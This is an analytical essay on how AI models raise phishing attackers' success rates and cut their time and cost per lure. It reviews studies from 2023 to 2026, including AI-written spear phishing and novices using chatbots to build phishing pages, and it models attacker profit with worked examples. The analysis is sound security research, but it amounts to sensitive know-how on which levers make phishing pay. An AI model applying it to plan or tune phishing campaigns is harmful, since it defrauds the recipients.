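# Two measures of AI help to phishing attackers: success per attempt, and time and cost per attempt

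## How success per attempt and cost per attempt combine

Phishing is an attempt to trick people into giving up money, passwords or other sensitive data, usually through an email whose sender poses as a legitimate business or reputable person. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives several similar definitions, some of which also require a fake website. The lure is the message meant to make a person click, reply or hand over information. In generic phishing, the attacker sends the same lure to many people, while in spear phishing the attacker researches the recipient and tailors the lure to them, for instance by mentioning a colleague or current project.

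AI models that can search the web and write fluent text may help attackers by making each lure more likely to work and by reducing the labour each lure takes, so that the same attacker can send many more. Some studies measure the first effect, some the second and a few both, and combining their results takes a little arithmetic.

### The old trade-off

For a long time, attackers had to choose between sending many poor messages and a few good ones. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, called an attack scalable if its cost grows more slowly than the number of people it reaches. Generic phishing is scalable because doubling the size of a mailing costs the sender very little. Herley granted that well-researched spear phishing may succeed far more often, but somebody has to look up each target, so its cost rises in proportion to the number of targets.

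Cisco's white paper *Email Attacks* (2011) gives rough estimates for mass phishing and spear-phishing campaigns. A typical mass campaign sent 1,000,000 messages for $2,000 and found 8 victims, while a typical spear-phishing campaign sent 1,000 messages for $10,000 and found 2. Each spear-phishing message was therefore 250 times as likely to produce a victim but cost 5,000 times as much, which raised the cost per victim from $250 to $5,000. The spear-phishing campaign still made more profit ($150,000 against $14,000), but only because Cisco valued each of its victims at $80,000 rather than $2,000. These estimates are fifteen years old and come from a company that sells email security, but they agree with the argument in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that targeting individuals is profitable only when they are worth much more than average.

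The same pressure exists outside phishing. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) treats the value of an attack as the profit per affected user times the number of users, minus the cost of developing it. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals prefer the popular program.

Faster tailoring would weaken this trade-off even if it made lures no more convincing. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) gives a worked example that assumes spear phishing by hand succeeds up to 66% of the time, and that an AI-automated version does equally well in about the time generic phishing takes. Under those assumptions, attackers would no longer have to trade success rate against time per attempt.

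### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the change AI makes to what an attacker can achieve, compared with a stated baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments that give AI to only some participants, avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement, when access to AI may change nothing or even make people worse at a task. It also recommends that researchers state the comparison explicitly, whether that is people working without AI, with an older tool or with a different AI system.

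The measured effect of AI on phishing success can depend on what it is compared with. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received an email that AI had researched and written, 54% clicked the link. The click rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, and 12% for a generic phishing email. The AI emails were therefore 4.5 times as likely to get a click as the generic email, but no more likely than the experts' emails.

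A baseline "without AI" is also getting harder to construct. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so a control group with ordinary internet access may be getting AI help. AI developers also do not always name a baseline. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous cyber capability specifies a comparison with attacks made without generative AI, while OpenAI's two thresholds specify no baseline.

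Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, define two ratios that keep the effects apart. Efficacy uplift is the probability of success per attempt with AI, divided by the probability without it. Volume uplift is the number of attacks with AI, divided by the number without it. Since the expected number of successes is the number of attacks times the probability of success, the two ratios multiply. An efficacy uplift of 2 and a volume uplift of 10 mean twenty times as many successful attacks. (AI could also raise the harm done by each success, a third channel that Anterola and colleagues include in their model.)

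### Three formulas and an invented example

Four quantities describe the sending of one message:

- p, the click rate, is the share of recipients who click the link.
- t, the time per message, is the human working time, in hours, spent on research and writing for one recipient.
- C, the cash cost per message, is the money spent on computing, searches and sending for one recipient.
- w is the value of an hour, meaning what the attacker could earn by doing something else.

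They give two measures of how productive an attacker is:

clicks per working hour = p/t

cost per click = (wt + C)/p

Getting from clicks to money takes two more quantities. The conversion rate q is the share of clicks that end in a gain for the attacker, and m is the money from one success. Then:

profit per message = mpq − wt − C

The profit formula follows the model of Heiding and colleagues. Their paper mistakenly prints the cost as wt − C, but their profit figures can be reproduced only with wt + C. None of the three formulas includes one-off costs, such as the work of building a phishing tool, which an attacker has to recover over the whole run of messages.

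A hypothetical attacker spends 10 minutes on each lure and gets a click from 10% of recipients, which works out to six lures and 0.6 clicks an hour. If better writing doubles the click rate, the attacker gets 1.2 clicks an hour. If a tool instead cuts the work to one minute per lure without changing the click rate, the attacker sends 60 lures and gets 6 clicks an hour. To compare these cases in dollars, suppose an hour of the attacker's time is worth $30, each message costs 5 cents in cash, and 2% of clicks bring in $200 each.

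| Time per message and click rate | Clicks per working hour | Cost per click | Profit per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, 10% | 0.6 | $50.50 | −$4.65 |
| 10 minutes, 20% | 1.2 | $25.25 | −$4.25 |
| 1 minute, 10% | 6 | $5.50 | −$0.15 |
| 1 minute, 20% | 12 | $2.75 | +$0.25 |

The two improvements multiply in their effect on clicks per hour and cost per click, but they add in their effect on profit per message, which can reverse their order of importance. Here, doubling the click rate adds another mpq, or 40 cents, to the expected revenue per message, while saving nine minutes is worth $4.50. This attack becomes profitable only with both changes. If a success brought $20,000 instead of $200, mpq would be $40, and doubling the click rate would be worth almost nine times as much per message as the saved time. An attacker targeting a finance director therefore has good reason to care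 about the click rate, p, while the time per message, t, probably matters more to one who writes to the general public.

### A ceiling on clicks, and almost none on speed

A click rate cannot pass 100%, so the efficacy uplift on clicks cannot exceed 1/p, where p is the baseline rate. An attacker who already gets clicks from 54% of recipients can gain at most a factor of 1.85. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) tested three human-written lures on 450 students each, and 42%, 45% and 78% of the students clicked. AI could have improved on the best of the three by at most a factor of 1.28. The practical limit is lower, because some people never open the email.

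So we may learn little about the AI from a small efficacy uplift over a strong baseline. The 2026 guidelines list this problem, called ceiling effects, among the threats to a valid trial. Experts who already do a task almost perfectly cannot score much higher with help. The ceiling hardly matters when the baseline is poor. In Cisco's mass campaign, filters blocked 99% of the messages and only about 15 people clicked for every million sent, which leaves room for an efficacy uplift by a factor of tens of thousands.

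Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change a ransomware scenario. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, possibly because a probability cannot exceed 1 while those quantities have no fixed upper limit.

Time per message can keep falling. Cutting it from ten minutes to one is a factor of 10, and cutting it from ten minutes to six seconds is a factor of 100. A program that does the research and writing unaided, as the tool of Heiding and colleagues did, reduces t to zero. Clicks per working hour is then no longer a meaningful number, and the cost per click falls to C/p, or 50 cents in the invented example. With no working time left to cut, doubling the click rate is again a good way to lower the cost per click, which it halves to 25 cents.

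Saving time produces more clicks only if the attacker has more people to write to. In an eight-hour day, the invented attacker can write to 48 people at ten minutes each and expect about 5 clicks. At one minute each, the attacker can write to 480 people and expect 48 clicks. But if only 50 people have what the attacker wants, such as the staff of one small firm, faster writing still brings 5 clicks, though it takes only 50 minutes. Doubling the click rate instead would bring 10. The faster method brings more clicks than the more persuasive one only when the list of worthwhile targets is more than twice as long as the attacker could have worked through by hand. Even with a long list, sending more messages makes a campaign easier to notice, as Herley observed of mass attacks.

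### From a click to a loss

Experiments count clicks because unique links make them easy to record and nobody has to lose money. But a click is only a stand-in for harm, and people drop out at each step that follows. In the first exercise of *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), 26% of participants clicked the link in a simulated phishing email and 17% went on to enter their data. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun ran a 15-month trial on more than 14,000 employees and measured clicks separately from more dangerous actions, such as submitting a password.

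Real attacks show a wider gap. *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020) monitored live phishing pages for a year and counted 4.8 million visitors. At least 7.42% of them gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction, which is about the most direct measurement of q available. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) studied attackers who used an employee's hijacked account to phish that person's colleagues. The median attacker gained one new account for every 542 colleagues targeted, although the counting method could miss some successes.

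A thief with a stolen bank password often still needs a "money mule", as Herley explained, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. The mule is a person who accepts the reversible transfer and sends on an irreversible one. Each mule can be used once or twice, and recruiting mules is what limits the business.

All of this is follow-up work, the attacker's labour after a click or reply, which t does not include. Heiding and colleagues also left it out of their calculation and warned that their profit estimates are probably too high as a result. Follow-up work reduces the gain from both kinds of help, especially the gain from speed. If every click in the invented example required half an hour of follow-up work, cutting the writing time to one minute would raise the number of clicks the attacker could win and deal with from about 0.46 to 1.5 an hour, multiplying it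 by 3.25 instead of ten. Doubling the click rate would multiply it by about 1.6 instead of two.

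## Small comparisons with and without a chatbot, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year researchers had begun to measure how much a chatbot could help a phishing attacker. Five small studies from 2023 to 2026 reported tailored emails for a cent or less, five minutes of work in place of 16 hours, click rates of up to 81%, five times as many novices finishing a phishing task, and a "success rate" of 94.3%. These results are not directly comparable, because two of the studies counted clicks, two counted finished pieces of work that never reached a target, and one measured only cost. Newer models have also surpassed the systems the studies tested.

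### Costing emails without sending them

Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, looked at how cheaply a language model could write phishing emails that normally take research. Hazell used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate individual emails for more than 600 British Members of Parliament, with personal details such as party, region and interests taken from their Wikipedia pages.

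An email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell also estimated that Claude, Anthropic's model, could write 1,000 such emails for $10 in under two hours, or a cent and about seven seconds each. Hazell, who had no formal background in cybersecurity, needed as little as a few hours to design the instructions, gather information on the MPs and generate hundreds of emails. If "a few" means five, that is half a minute per MP, and a second campaign could reuse most of the work.

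For the cost formula, (wt + C)/p, the study gives a figure for the computing part of C and a rough idea of t, but nothing for p, because Hazell reported no responses from MPs. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* also noted that the early research in general never tested its emails on anyone. The cost per click depends heavily on p. At 3 cents an email, a click costs 30 cents if one recipient in ten clicks and $30 if one in a thousand does.

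The evidence for the emails' quality is Hazell's own reading of them. GPT-4 used far more personal detail than the older GPT-3, though Hazell conceded that parts of the emails could seem "exaggerated or contrived". MPs are also an easy case because each has a public biography in a standard place, whereas an attacker writing to a small firm's accounts department has to find the facts first. Hazell did not time a human doing the same job, so the study does not show how many times faster or cheaper the AI was.

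Hazell mentions SNAP_R, a program from before the chatbot era that wrote phishing tweets. In a small experiment, it worked six times as fast as a human and got a similar click rate. But building it took considerable expertise, and it could write only basic tweets. By 2023, someone without that expertise could get whole emails from a commercial chatbot.

### Five minutes against 16 hours

In October 2023, Stephanie Carruthers of IBM's X-Force Red, a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them, published a comparison of phishing emails written by ChatGPT and by her team (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). According to her account in Security Intelligence, ChatGPT and the team wrote one email each, and each email went to more than 800 employees of a global healthcare company. Success meant a click on the link. The success rate was 14% for the human email and 11% for the AI email, so the efficacy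 uplift was about 0.8, meaning that AI made the attack slightly less effective.

That gap could be due to chance. With 800 recipients for each email, the 95% confidence interval (the usual range for how far chance could have moved a result) runs from no difference to about six points in the humans' favour. The difference in reporting is clearer. According to SecurityWeek's *The $64k Question*, recipients reported 52% of the human emails as suspicious and 59% of the AI emails, a gap that chance would rarely produce in groups of this size. In a real attack, early reports would let a company warn the rest of its staff.

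But the test used only two emails for its 1,600 recipients, and the emails differed in more than who wrote them. The IBM team had searched LinkedIn, the company's blog and the employer-review site Glassdoor, and found a recently launched wellness programme to write about. ChatGPT worked from the general concerns of healthcare employees and chose career advancement. The test therefore compared a researched email with an unresearched one. Carruthers attributed the humans' win partly to that difference and partly to the AI email's long subject line. A different pair of emails could easily have reversed the three-point gap.

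Selection may also have affected the overall click rates. Three organisations had agreed to take part, but two withdrew after reading the emails because they expected too many employees to click. The one that stayed may have had more cautious staff, or at least more confidence in them.

The team generally takes sixteen hours to produce an email, not counting the technical set-up. ChatGPT took five minutes, but only once Carruthers had the right five prompts. She told SecurityWeek that she had spent hours finding them and that the first results were "garbage". If the search took eight hours, the first AI email needed about half as much work as a human one. The saving would approach the advertised factor of 192 only from the second email on.

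Each email was also written once and sent to 800 people. Spread over those recipients, 16 hours is 72 seconds each, so that is the most AI could save per message. For the invented attacker, an hour is worth $30 and a click is worth $4 on average (2% of clicks bring in $200). By using the AI email, this attacker would lose 24 clicks, worth $96, and save almost 16 hours, worth about $478. With a list of more than about 4,000 people, the human email would be better, because its extra clicks grow with the list while the writing time stays the same. In spear phishing, the time saved would also grow with the list.

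### Four gift-card emails

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* compared AI with two baselines. The researchers recruited 112 people at Harvard, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 28. Every email offered a gift from Starbucks. The control group got an existing phishing email from the internet. The second group got one written by GPT-4, and the third got one the researchers wrote by hand using the V-Triad, a set of expert rules for deceptive messages. The fourth group got one the researchers produced with both GPT-4 and the V-Triad, checking and improving the output themselves.

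Anyone who did not click got the same email again three days later, and a click on either email counted as success. The researchers reported two click rates for each group. The lower rate includes everyone, while the higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered the follow-up survey, because they may not have been reading their email.

| Email | Click rate, everyone | Click rate, active only | Share counted as active | Estimated minutes for 112 recipients | Estimated cost per click |
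|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 19% | 28% | 68% | 15 | $1.17 |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% | 68% | 5 | $0.25 |
| GPT-4 with expert rules | 43% | 81% | 53% | 127 | $4.40 |
| Expert rules by hand | 69% | 79% | 87% | 590 | $13.30 |

Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the share of people counted as active. The combined emails have such a wide range because almost half of that group was not counted as active, compared with about an eighth of the group that got the handwritten email. The higher rates are also biased upwards, because a person who clicked always counted as active, while a person who saw through the email counted only if they answered a survey. The lower rates are biased downwards, since some people may never have opened the message. The 81% figure, though the highest in the table, is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 with expert help beat the experts.

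Different summaries of this experiment give different single figures. In *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) gave the midpoints of the ranges: 37% for GPT-4, 62% for the combination and 74% for the handwritten email. They also wrote that 60% of participants "fell victim" to AI-automated phishing, which fits the emails that humans had edited (62%) and not the automated ones (37%). The original cost calculation used 66% for the handwritten email, although the experiment's range starts at 69%. A reader can therefore find 30%, 37%, 44% or 60% given as the success rate of AI phishing, all from the same 112 people. Readers could also easily count those people twice, because Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024) published the experiment again in a journal, *IEEE Access*, under a slightly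 different title.

Groups of 28 can show only large differences. The 95% interval for the gap between two of these click rates extends roughly 23 to 25 points either way. GPT-4's 11-point lead over the generic email is well within that margin, so the experiment does not establish that GPT-4's email worked any better than the generic one. The handwritten email's 39-point lead over GPT-4's exceeds that margin. But each group saw only one email, as in IBM's test, and the emails differed in several ways. For example, GPT-4's email did not name the university, while the combined version named it and included a logo.

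The study also provides little evidence about spear phishing proper. Participants had filled in a form about their hobbies, shopping and newsletters, but their answers varied so much that the researchers chose a single brand for everybody. When the researchers later asked people why they had or had not clicked, they found that the free gift card had attracted some and alarmed others. They took this as a sign that personal tailoring would help, but had not tested it. A later experiment with 101 people used individual tailoring, and Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report it in the journal version of *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*.

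The last two columns of the table come from the researchers' rough estimate of an attacker's costs. They valued an hour at $100, ignored cash costs and divided the labour cost by the expected number of clicks, using the lower click rates except for the 66% mentioned above. (They print the labour cost of the handwritten emails as $98.33, which should be $983.33, but the cost per click is right.) Adding GPT-4 to the expert method cuts the estimated cost per click by two-thirds because the work shrinks from 590 minutes to 127, even though the assumed click rate falls from 66% to 43%. With the active-only click rates, the cost per click falls by almost four-fifths, from $11.11 to $2.33.

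I would not lean on those dollar amounts.

The minutes are estimates. For the handwritten emails, they include time spent collecting personal information about each recipient, although the tested emails barely used such information. The sketch therefore combines the working time of one kind of attack with the click rate of another.

### Success as a finished product

Mishra and Varshney (2025), in *Jailbreaking Generative AI*, randomised the would-be attackers instead of the recipients. Their 30 participants were first-year undergraduates from outside computer science and electrical engineering, with no experience of phishing or web programming. Each had to write a phishing-style email and build a matching web page with username and password fields. Fifteen could use the internet but no AI, and the other 15 could use only AI systems such as ChatGPT. All 15 in the AI group finished, compared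 with 3 in the internet group. Mishra and Varshney describe this fivefold increase as a 400% improvement.

The evidence for an increase is convincing, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 4% to 48% for 3 out of 15, and 78% to 100% for 15 out of 15. Based on the ends of those ranges, the true increase could be as small as a factor of 1.6 or as large as a factor of 20 or more. The students may also have learned from a chatbot faster than most novices would, since all of them had recently passed the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes.

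The time saving is even harder to interpret. The internet group worked for about seven hours on average and the AI group for three, a reported fall of 57%. But 12 of the 15 people in the internet group never finished, so seven hours is mostly the time they spent before stopping. The average would have been higher, by an unknown amount, if they had continued until they succeeded. Mishra and Varshney give no spread for either average. They also report that the AI group completed 5 tasks per hour, but they calculated this by dividing 15 completed tasks by the three hours each person took on average. The actual rate was one task per person every three hours. The internet group's rate has the same error, so the ratio between the two rates, nearly 12, is unaffected.

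Completing the task is weak evidence that the result would deceive anyone. The students sent no emails and collected no passwords, and a clumsy email with a working web page could count as complete, so even a 100% completion rate is compatible with a click rate of zero. The experiment also doesn't measure time per message, because building the page is a one-off job. It does suggest that AI could increase the number of people able to attempt phishing, which would raise the volume of attacks separately from any effect of faster writing.

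The 94.3% comes from a 2026 evaluation of lures based on people's public Instagram posts. The researchers had five models write nearly 18,000 emails from the posts of 200 users, and sent none of them. For a separate comparison of cost, each model made 105 attempts, covering seven types of deception, five kinds of personal detail and three users. GPT-4 "succeeded" in 99 of its 105 attempts (94.3%). The other models' rates ranged from 78.1% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to 60% for its smaller Gemma 7B.

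No recipient was involved, so these cannot be click rates. The researchers do not define success in their discussion of costs, but elsewhere they call a request successful when the model produces a spear-phishing email. The 94.3% is therefore probably the share of attempts in which GPT-4 produced a usable email. Using that number for p would be a serious mistake. An attacker who pays a cent per email and gets clicks from 10% of recipients pays 10 cents per click, roughly nine times what the 94.3% would imply.

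The researchers put the cost at $0.002 to $0.004 per email, and under one cent even in the most expensive case. Their own figures give slightly more for GPT-4, about 1.2 cents. It read about 553 tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge for) and wrote about 208 per email, at quoted prices of $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. The difference hardly matters to an attacker. The estimate's omissions matter more, because it assumes the attacker already has the personal details and leaves out collecting the posts, sending the emails and any human work. GPT-4 took an average of 5.3 seconds to write an email, and the other models averaged between 0.6 and 17 seconds.

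Testing the emails on the people they targeted would have raised serious ethical problems, so the researchers asked 70 strangers to rate screenshots instead. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the AI emails averaged 2.75 and real phishing emails 4.44. Raters who saw the AI emails found them less suspicious than genuine business emails, which averaged 3.11 in that group. This is some evidence that the writing was convincing, but the comparison with real phishing emails was weak because those came from a database of reported attacks, so somebody had already recognised them as phishing. The raters also judged emails about other people's lives, with the links removed, and never had to decide whether to click.

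### The five studies compared

The table keeps each study's own baseline and measure of success. Arrows run from the baseline to the result with AI.

| Study | Baseline | Meaning of success | Change in success | Change in time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell | None | Not measured | Not measured | From under 1 cent to a few cents per email; no human comparison |
| IBM, in Security Intelligence | One researched email by IBM's team | Click on a link | 14% → 11% | About 16 hours → 5 minutes per shared email, plus hours spent finding prompts |
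| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | A generic email | Click on a link in either of two mailings | 19–28% → 30–44% with GPT-4 | 15 → 5 minutes for 112 recipients (estimates) |
| The same experiment | A handwritten email using expert rules | Click on a link in either of two mailings | 69–79% → 43–81% with GPT-4 and expert rules | 590 → 127 minutes for 112 recipients (estimates) |
| Mishra and Varshney | Novices with the internet but no AI | Finishing an email and a web page | 3 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 7 → 3 hours on average, though most of the baseline group never finished |
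| Instagram-based evaluation, 2026 | None for the success rate | Most likely, producing a usable email | 94.3% with GPT-4; no comparison | About 1 cent or less per email; no human comparison |

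## The 2024 experiment: equal click rates, far less time

Unlike those five studies, the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues sent people emails that AI had tailored to them individually. Their tool looked up each recipient on the web, wrote an email and sent it. They also timed the same work done by hand, so the experiment covers both success per attempt and time per attempt. The 2026 journal version reports the same click rates as the 2024 preprint. It adds confidence intervals and more detail on the method, and changes some inputs to the profit calculation behind the much-quoted fiftyfold increase.

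### Four groups of about 25

The researchers recruited people through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses, offering a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Volunteers stated their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". They learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the researchers had tracked their clicks. The 101 participants, mostly students and researchers themselves, were randomly divided into four groups.

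The control group got a generic email, adapted from spam in the researchers' own inboxes, that advertised a paid research workshop. The researchers wrote the "human expert" email themselves, using the V-Triad and psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence, such as authority and scarcity. It invited students to become research assistants at a well-known university and gave an application deadline.

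The tool produced the third group's emails without human help. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write an email about that person's work. The same tool produced the fourth group's emails, but two of the researchers checked every profile and email and could change them before sending.

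| Email | People who clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human checks | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The counts follow from the percentages in the paper, and the intervals use the same method (Wilson's) as the journal version.

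The researchers themselves judged 88% of the tool's profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described the wrong person. When participants were asked about the emails, about 40% of the answers in the two AI groups mentioned personal relevance as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group.

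### How equal is "on par"?

Heiding and colleagues describe the automated emails as "on par" with the expert email. The two click rates are almost identical, but the 95% interval for the gap between them extends about 26 percentage points either way. AI's efficacy uplift over the expert email could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.7. The experiment therefore did not detect a difference, but it was too imprecise to show that the two methods work equally well.

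The experiment was unlikely to detect a moderate difference in click rates between the AI and expert emails. The researchers chose their sample size on the assumption that the effect would be large, as it was between the generic email and the others. With groups this small, the true click rates for AI and the expert would have had to differ by roughly 35 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring the difference to within 10 points either way would take about 190 people per group, and to within 5 points about 760.

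The two-point lead of the human-checked emails means even less. Both AI groups produced 14 clicks, and the human-checked group's rate is higher only because it had one fewer person.

The evidence that AI beats the generic email is much stronger. The gap is 42 percentage points, with an interval of 17 to 61, and the efficacy uplift is about 4.7 (4.5 using the rounded click rates), with an interval of 1.5 to 14. Some later reports give only this comparison. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*, for example, compares a 54% click rate for AI with 12% for "standard malicious messages".

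But the generic email was a weak baseline. It asked for $320, while the expert email offered a research position. Its text in the preprint gives the workshop's starting date as 1 February 2024, but the sample emails for the expert and AI groups have deadlines in mid-November 2024. If all the groups got their emails at about the same time, the control group's email was about a workshop that had started nine months earlier. A competent generic email might have had a click rate above 12%.

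On the other hand, the researchers had toned down the control email until spam filters let it through. Filters block most messages in a real mass campaign, so its click rate per message sent could be far below 12%. The researchers had expected less than 5%.

A formatting mistake also makes the expert result harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered the last 25 words instead of a short phrase. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended (38%). Heiding and colleagues suggest that the larger link may have caught people's attention, or that a visible mistake made the email seem more human, but they note that the difference could be chance. If the mistake helped, the correctly formatted email would have been less effective than AI's, but with only 13 recipients, the interval around that 38% runs from 18% to 64%.

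According to the preprint, only 60 of the 101 participants "showed activity" after signing up, meaning that they claimed their gift card or donation within a week or clicked the phishing link. The journal version leaves this out of its results. Heiding and colleagues suggested that some of the inactive participants rarely read their email, in which case the click rates among people who saw the messages would be higher. That is plausible, but the measure has the same bias as the one in the 2023 gift-card experiment, because it counted all 44 people who clicked as active but only 16 of the 57 who did not. In any case, the cost per click should be calculated from the rates among all recipients, because an attacker pays for unread messages too.

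### Thirty-four minutes for an email nobody received

Two of the researchers did the tool's work by hand for four targets to find out how long it would take a person, trying to gather as much information as the tool usually did. Research took an average of 23 minutes 27 seconds and writing took another 10 minutes 10 seconds, or about 34 minutes per target in total. Checking and correcting the AI's work took 2 minutes 41 seconds per message: 1 minute 5 seconds for the profile and 1 minute 36 seconds for the email.

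AI with human checks thus reduced the working time by 92%, a factor of 12.5. Full automation removed the working time per message altogether and cost about four cents per email in fees for the AI models. (The journal version's discussion attaches the 92% to the fully automated emails, and its conclusion describes it as a 92% cut in costs. It is really the saving in working time with human checks.)

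Much of the checking may have been unnecessary. The researchers corrected the background research for only 8% of the emails and the text for 48%, and three-quarters of the text changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two. Even an email that needed no changes took about a minute to read.

Four targets is a very small sample for estimating the manual time, and the paper gives no range. Some people are much easier to research than others, and a criminal who does this every day might work faster than two academics. Still, the average would have to be far too high to erase a 12.5-fold difference.

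The more serious problem is that nobody received the individually researched and written emails that took 34 minutes each. All 24 people in the expert group got the same email, which offered work on interdisciplinary projects so that it would suit everyone. The 54% click rate is therefore for a shared email aimed at students in general, and the experiment has no click rate for individually tailored human emails.

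An expert who had spent 34 minutes on each person might have got clicks from more than 54% of them. In that case, AI would match a good shared email but fall short of the best human work. But the extra research might also have added little, since AI's individually tailored emails got no more clicks than the shared email did.

The mismatch also makes the human method look slower than it was. Suppose the shared email took 34 minutes to produce. Spread over 24 recipients, that is 84 seconds each, about half the time the researchers spent checking each AI email. Using the formula for clicks per working hour, p/t:

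| Method | Working time per recipient | Click rate | Clicks per working hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert email for 24 people | 1:24 (assumed) | 54% | 23 |
| AI with human checks | 2:41 | 56% | 12.5 |
| Individual emails by hand | 33:37 | 54% (assumed) | 1 |

AI with human checks is about 13 times as productive as writing individual emails by hand, if the hand-tailored emails also get a 54% click rate. It is only about half as productive as sending the email that the expert group actually received. Full automation uses no working time.

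Which comparison is fairer depends on the recipients. University students and researchers are close to ideal for a shared email, because most of them could plausibly want a research position. Heiding and colleagues say that such an email would probably do badly with a larger, more varied group. An attacker with a mixed list would have to write a new email for every kind of recipient, and at some point it would make sense to tailor each message. For that attacker, 34 minutes is a reasonable baseline for time, but the matching click rate is unknown. Measuring it with a fifth group of 25 people, each sent a hand-tailored email, would have taken about 14 hours' work.

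### Why the profit table uses other times

The times in the paper's profit table differ from the measured ones.

| Email | Measured working time | Time in the profit table |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Not reported | 15 minutes |
| Human expert | 33:37, for individual emails | 30 minutes |
| Fully automated AI | None | 1 minute |
| AI with human checks | 2:41 | 4:24 |

According to the preprint, the table gives the average time needed to create an email, including research. For the first three groups, Heiding and colleagues entered a fixed number of minutes, which they said did not "vary meaningfully by individual". The 30 minutes for the expert email look rounded from the manual timing, and they apply to each recipient, as if the expert had written 24 separate emails.

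The one minute listed for full automation is odd because the tool needed no human help. A likely reason is that the table reports profit per hour of work, which is undefined when working time is zero. One minute is also about how long the researchers took to review an email that needed no changes. The preprint's explanation assigns that minute to "the AI group that used human intervention", but the table puts it in the column for full automation.

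For the human-checked group, the researchers used the time they had recorded for each participant. Neither version of the paper explains why these times average 4:24 when the text reports 2:41 for what seems to be the same work. The standard error of 58 seconds implies a standard deviation of almost five minutes, so a few emails must have taken much longer than the rest. Perhaps the two averages treat those emails differently. The profit table's figures reduce the time saving from a factor of 12.5 to about 7.

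### Has AI passed the experts since?

Heiding and colleagues present their result as a large improvement on 2023, when AI needed human help to match experts. They would have left 71% of the new emails unchanged, compared with 25% of the 2023 emails. But they rated both sets themselves, and the 2023 scores are all multiples of 25%, which suggests they come from as few as four emails. The click rates are also hard to compare, because the 2023 emails offered every recipient a Starbucks gift card.

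Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports a longer series of comparisons between simulated phishing by AI and by the company's red teams, the staff who play attackers. The recipients were employees of Hoxhunt's customers. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells phishing training and its report advertises the AI tool that outperformed the red teams.

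| Date of test | Click rate, AI | Click rate, human testers | AI rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 0.69 |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.91 |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 1.24 |

Hoxhunt says AI's performance relative to humans has improved by 55% since 2023, a figure it gets by adding the 31% by which AI trailed in 2023 to the 24% by which it led in 2025. But the ratio in the last column rose by 79%.

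However, AI's click rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023. The ratio rose because the human testers' rate fell by almost half, as Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) pointed out. All the recipients had trained on Hoxhunt's platform, so they may have become better at recognising the kind of email its testers write.

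Hoxhunt also warns against direct comparisons with 2023, because the method changed. In the first test, ChatGPT and the human testers each wrote an attack from the same single prompt. The later tests used a purpose-built AI agent that had details such as each recipient's role and country. The last two rounds, about four months apart, are therefore better evidence of progress. Between them, the click rate for AI attacks rose by a third, while the rate for human attacks barely moved. In November 2024, AI did better than the human testers only against novices, but by March 2025 it did at least as well against users of every skill level.

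Chance is unlikely to explain AI's rise, since Hoxhunt's agent sent 70,000 simulated attacks in each of those rounds. The design is a bigger concern. The agent both invented new attacks and improved attacks that people had written, and Hoxhunt does not report the two sets of results separately, so some of AI's success may be due to the human testers. Hoxhunt also does not say how many human-written emails it sent, or whether it randomly assigned recipients to the AI and human emails.

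Hoxhunt's numbers also vary between publications. Hoxhunt (2023) described the first test as an analysis of more than 53,000 users, while the 2025 report describes a user base of over 2.5 million. A Hoxhunt podcast page gives the number of simulations as "50,000+".

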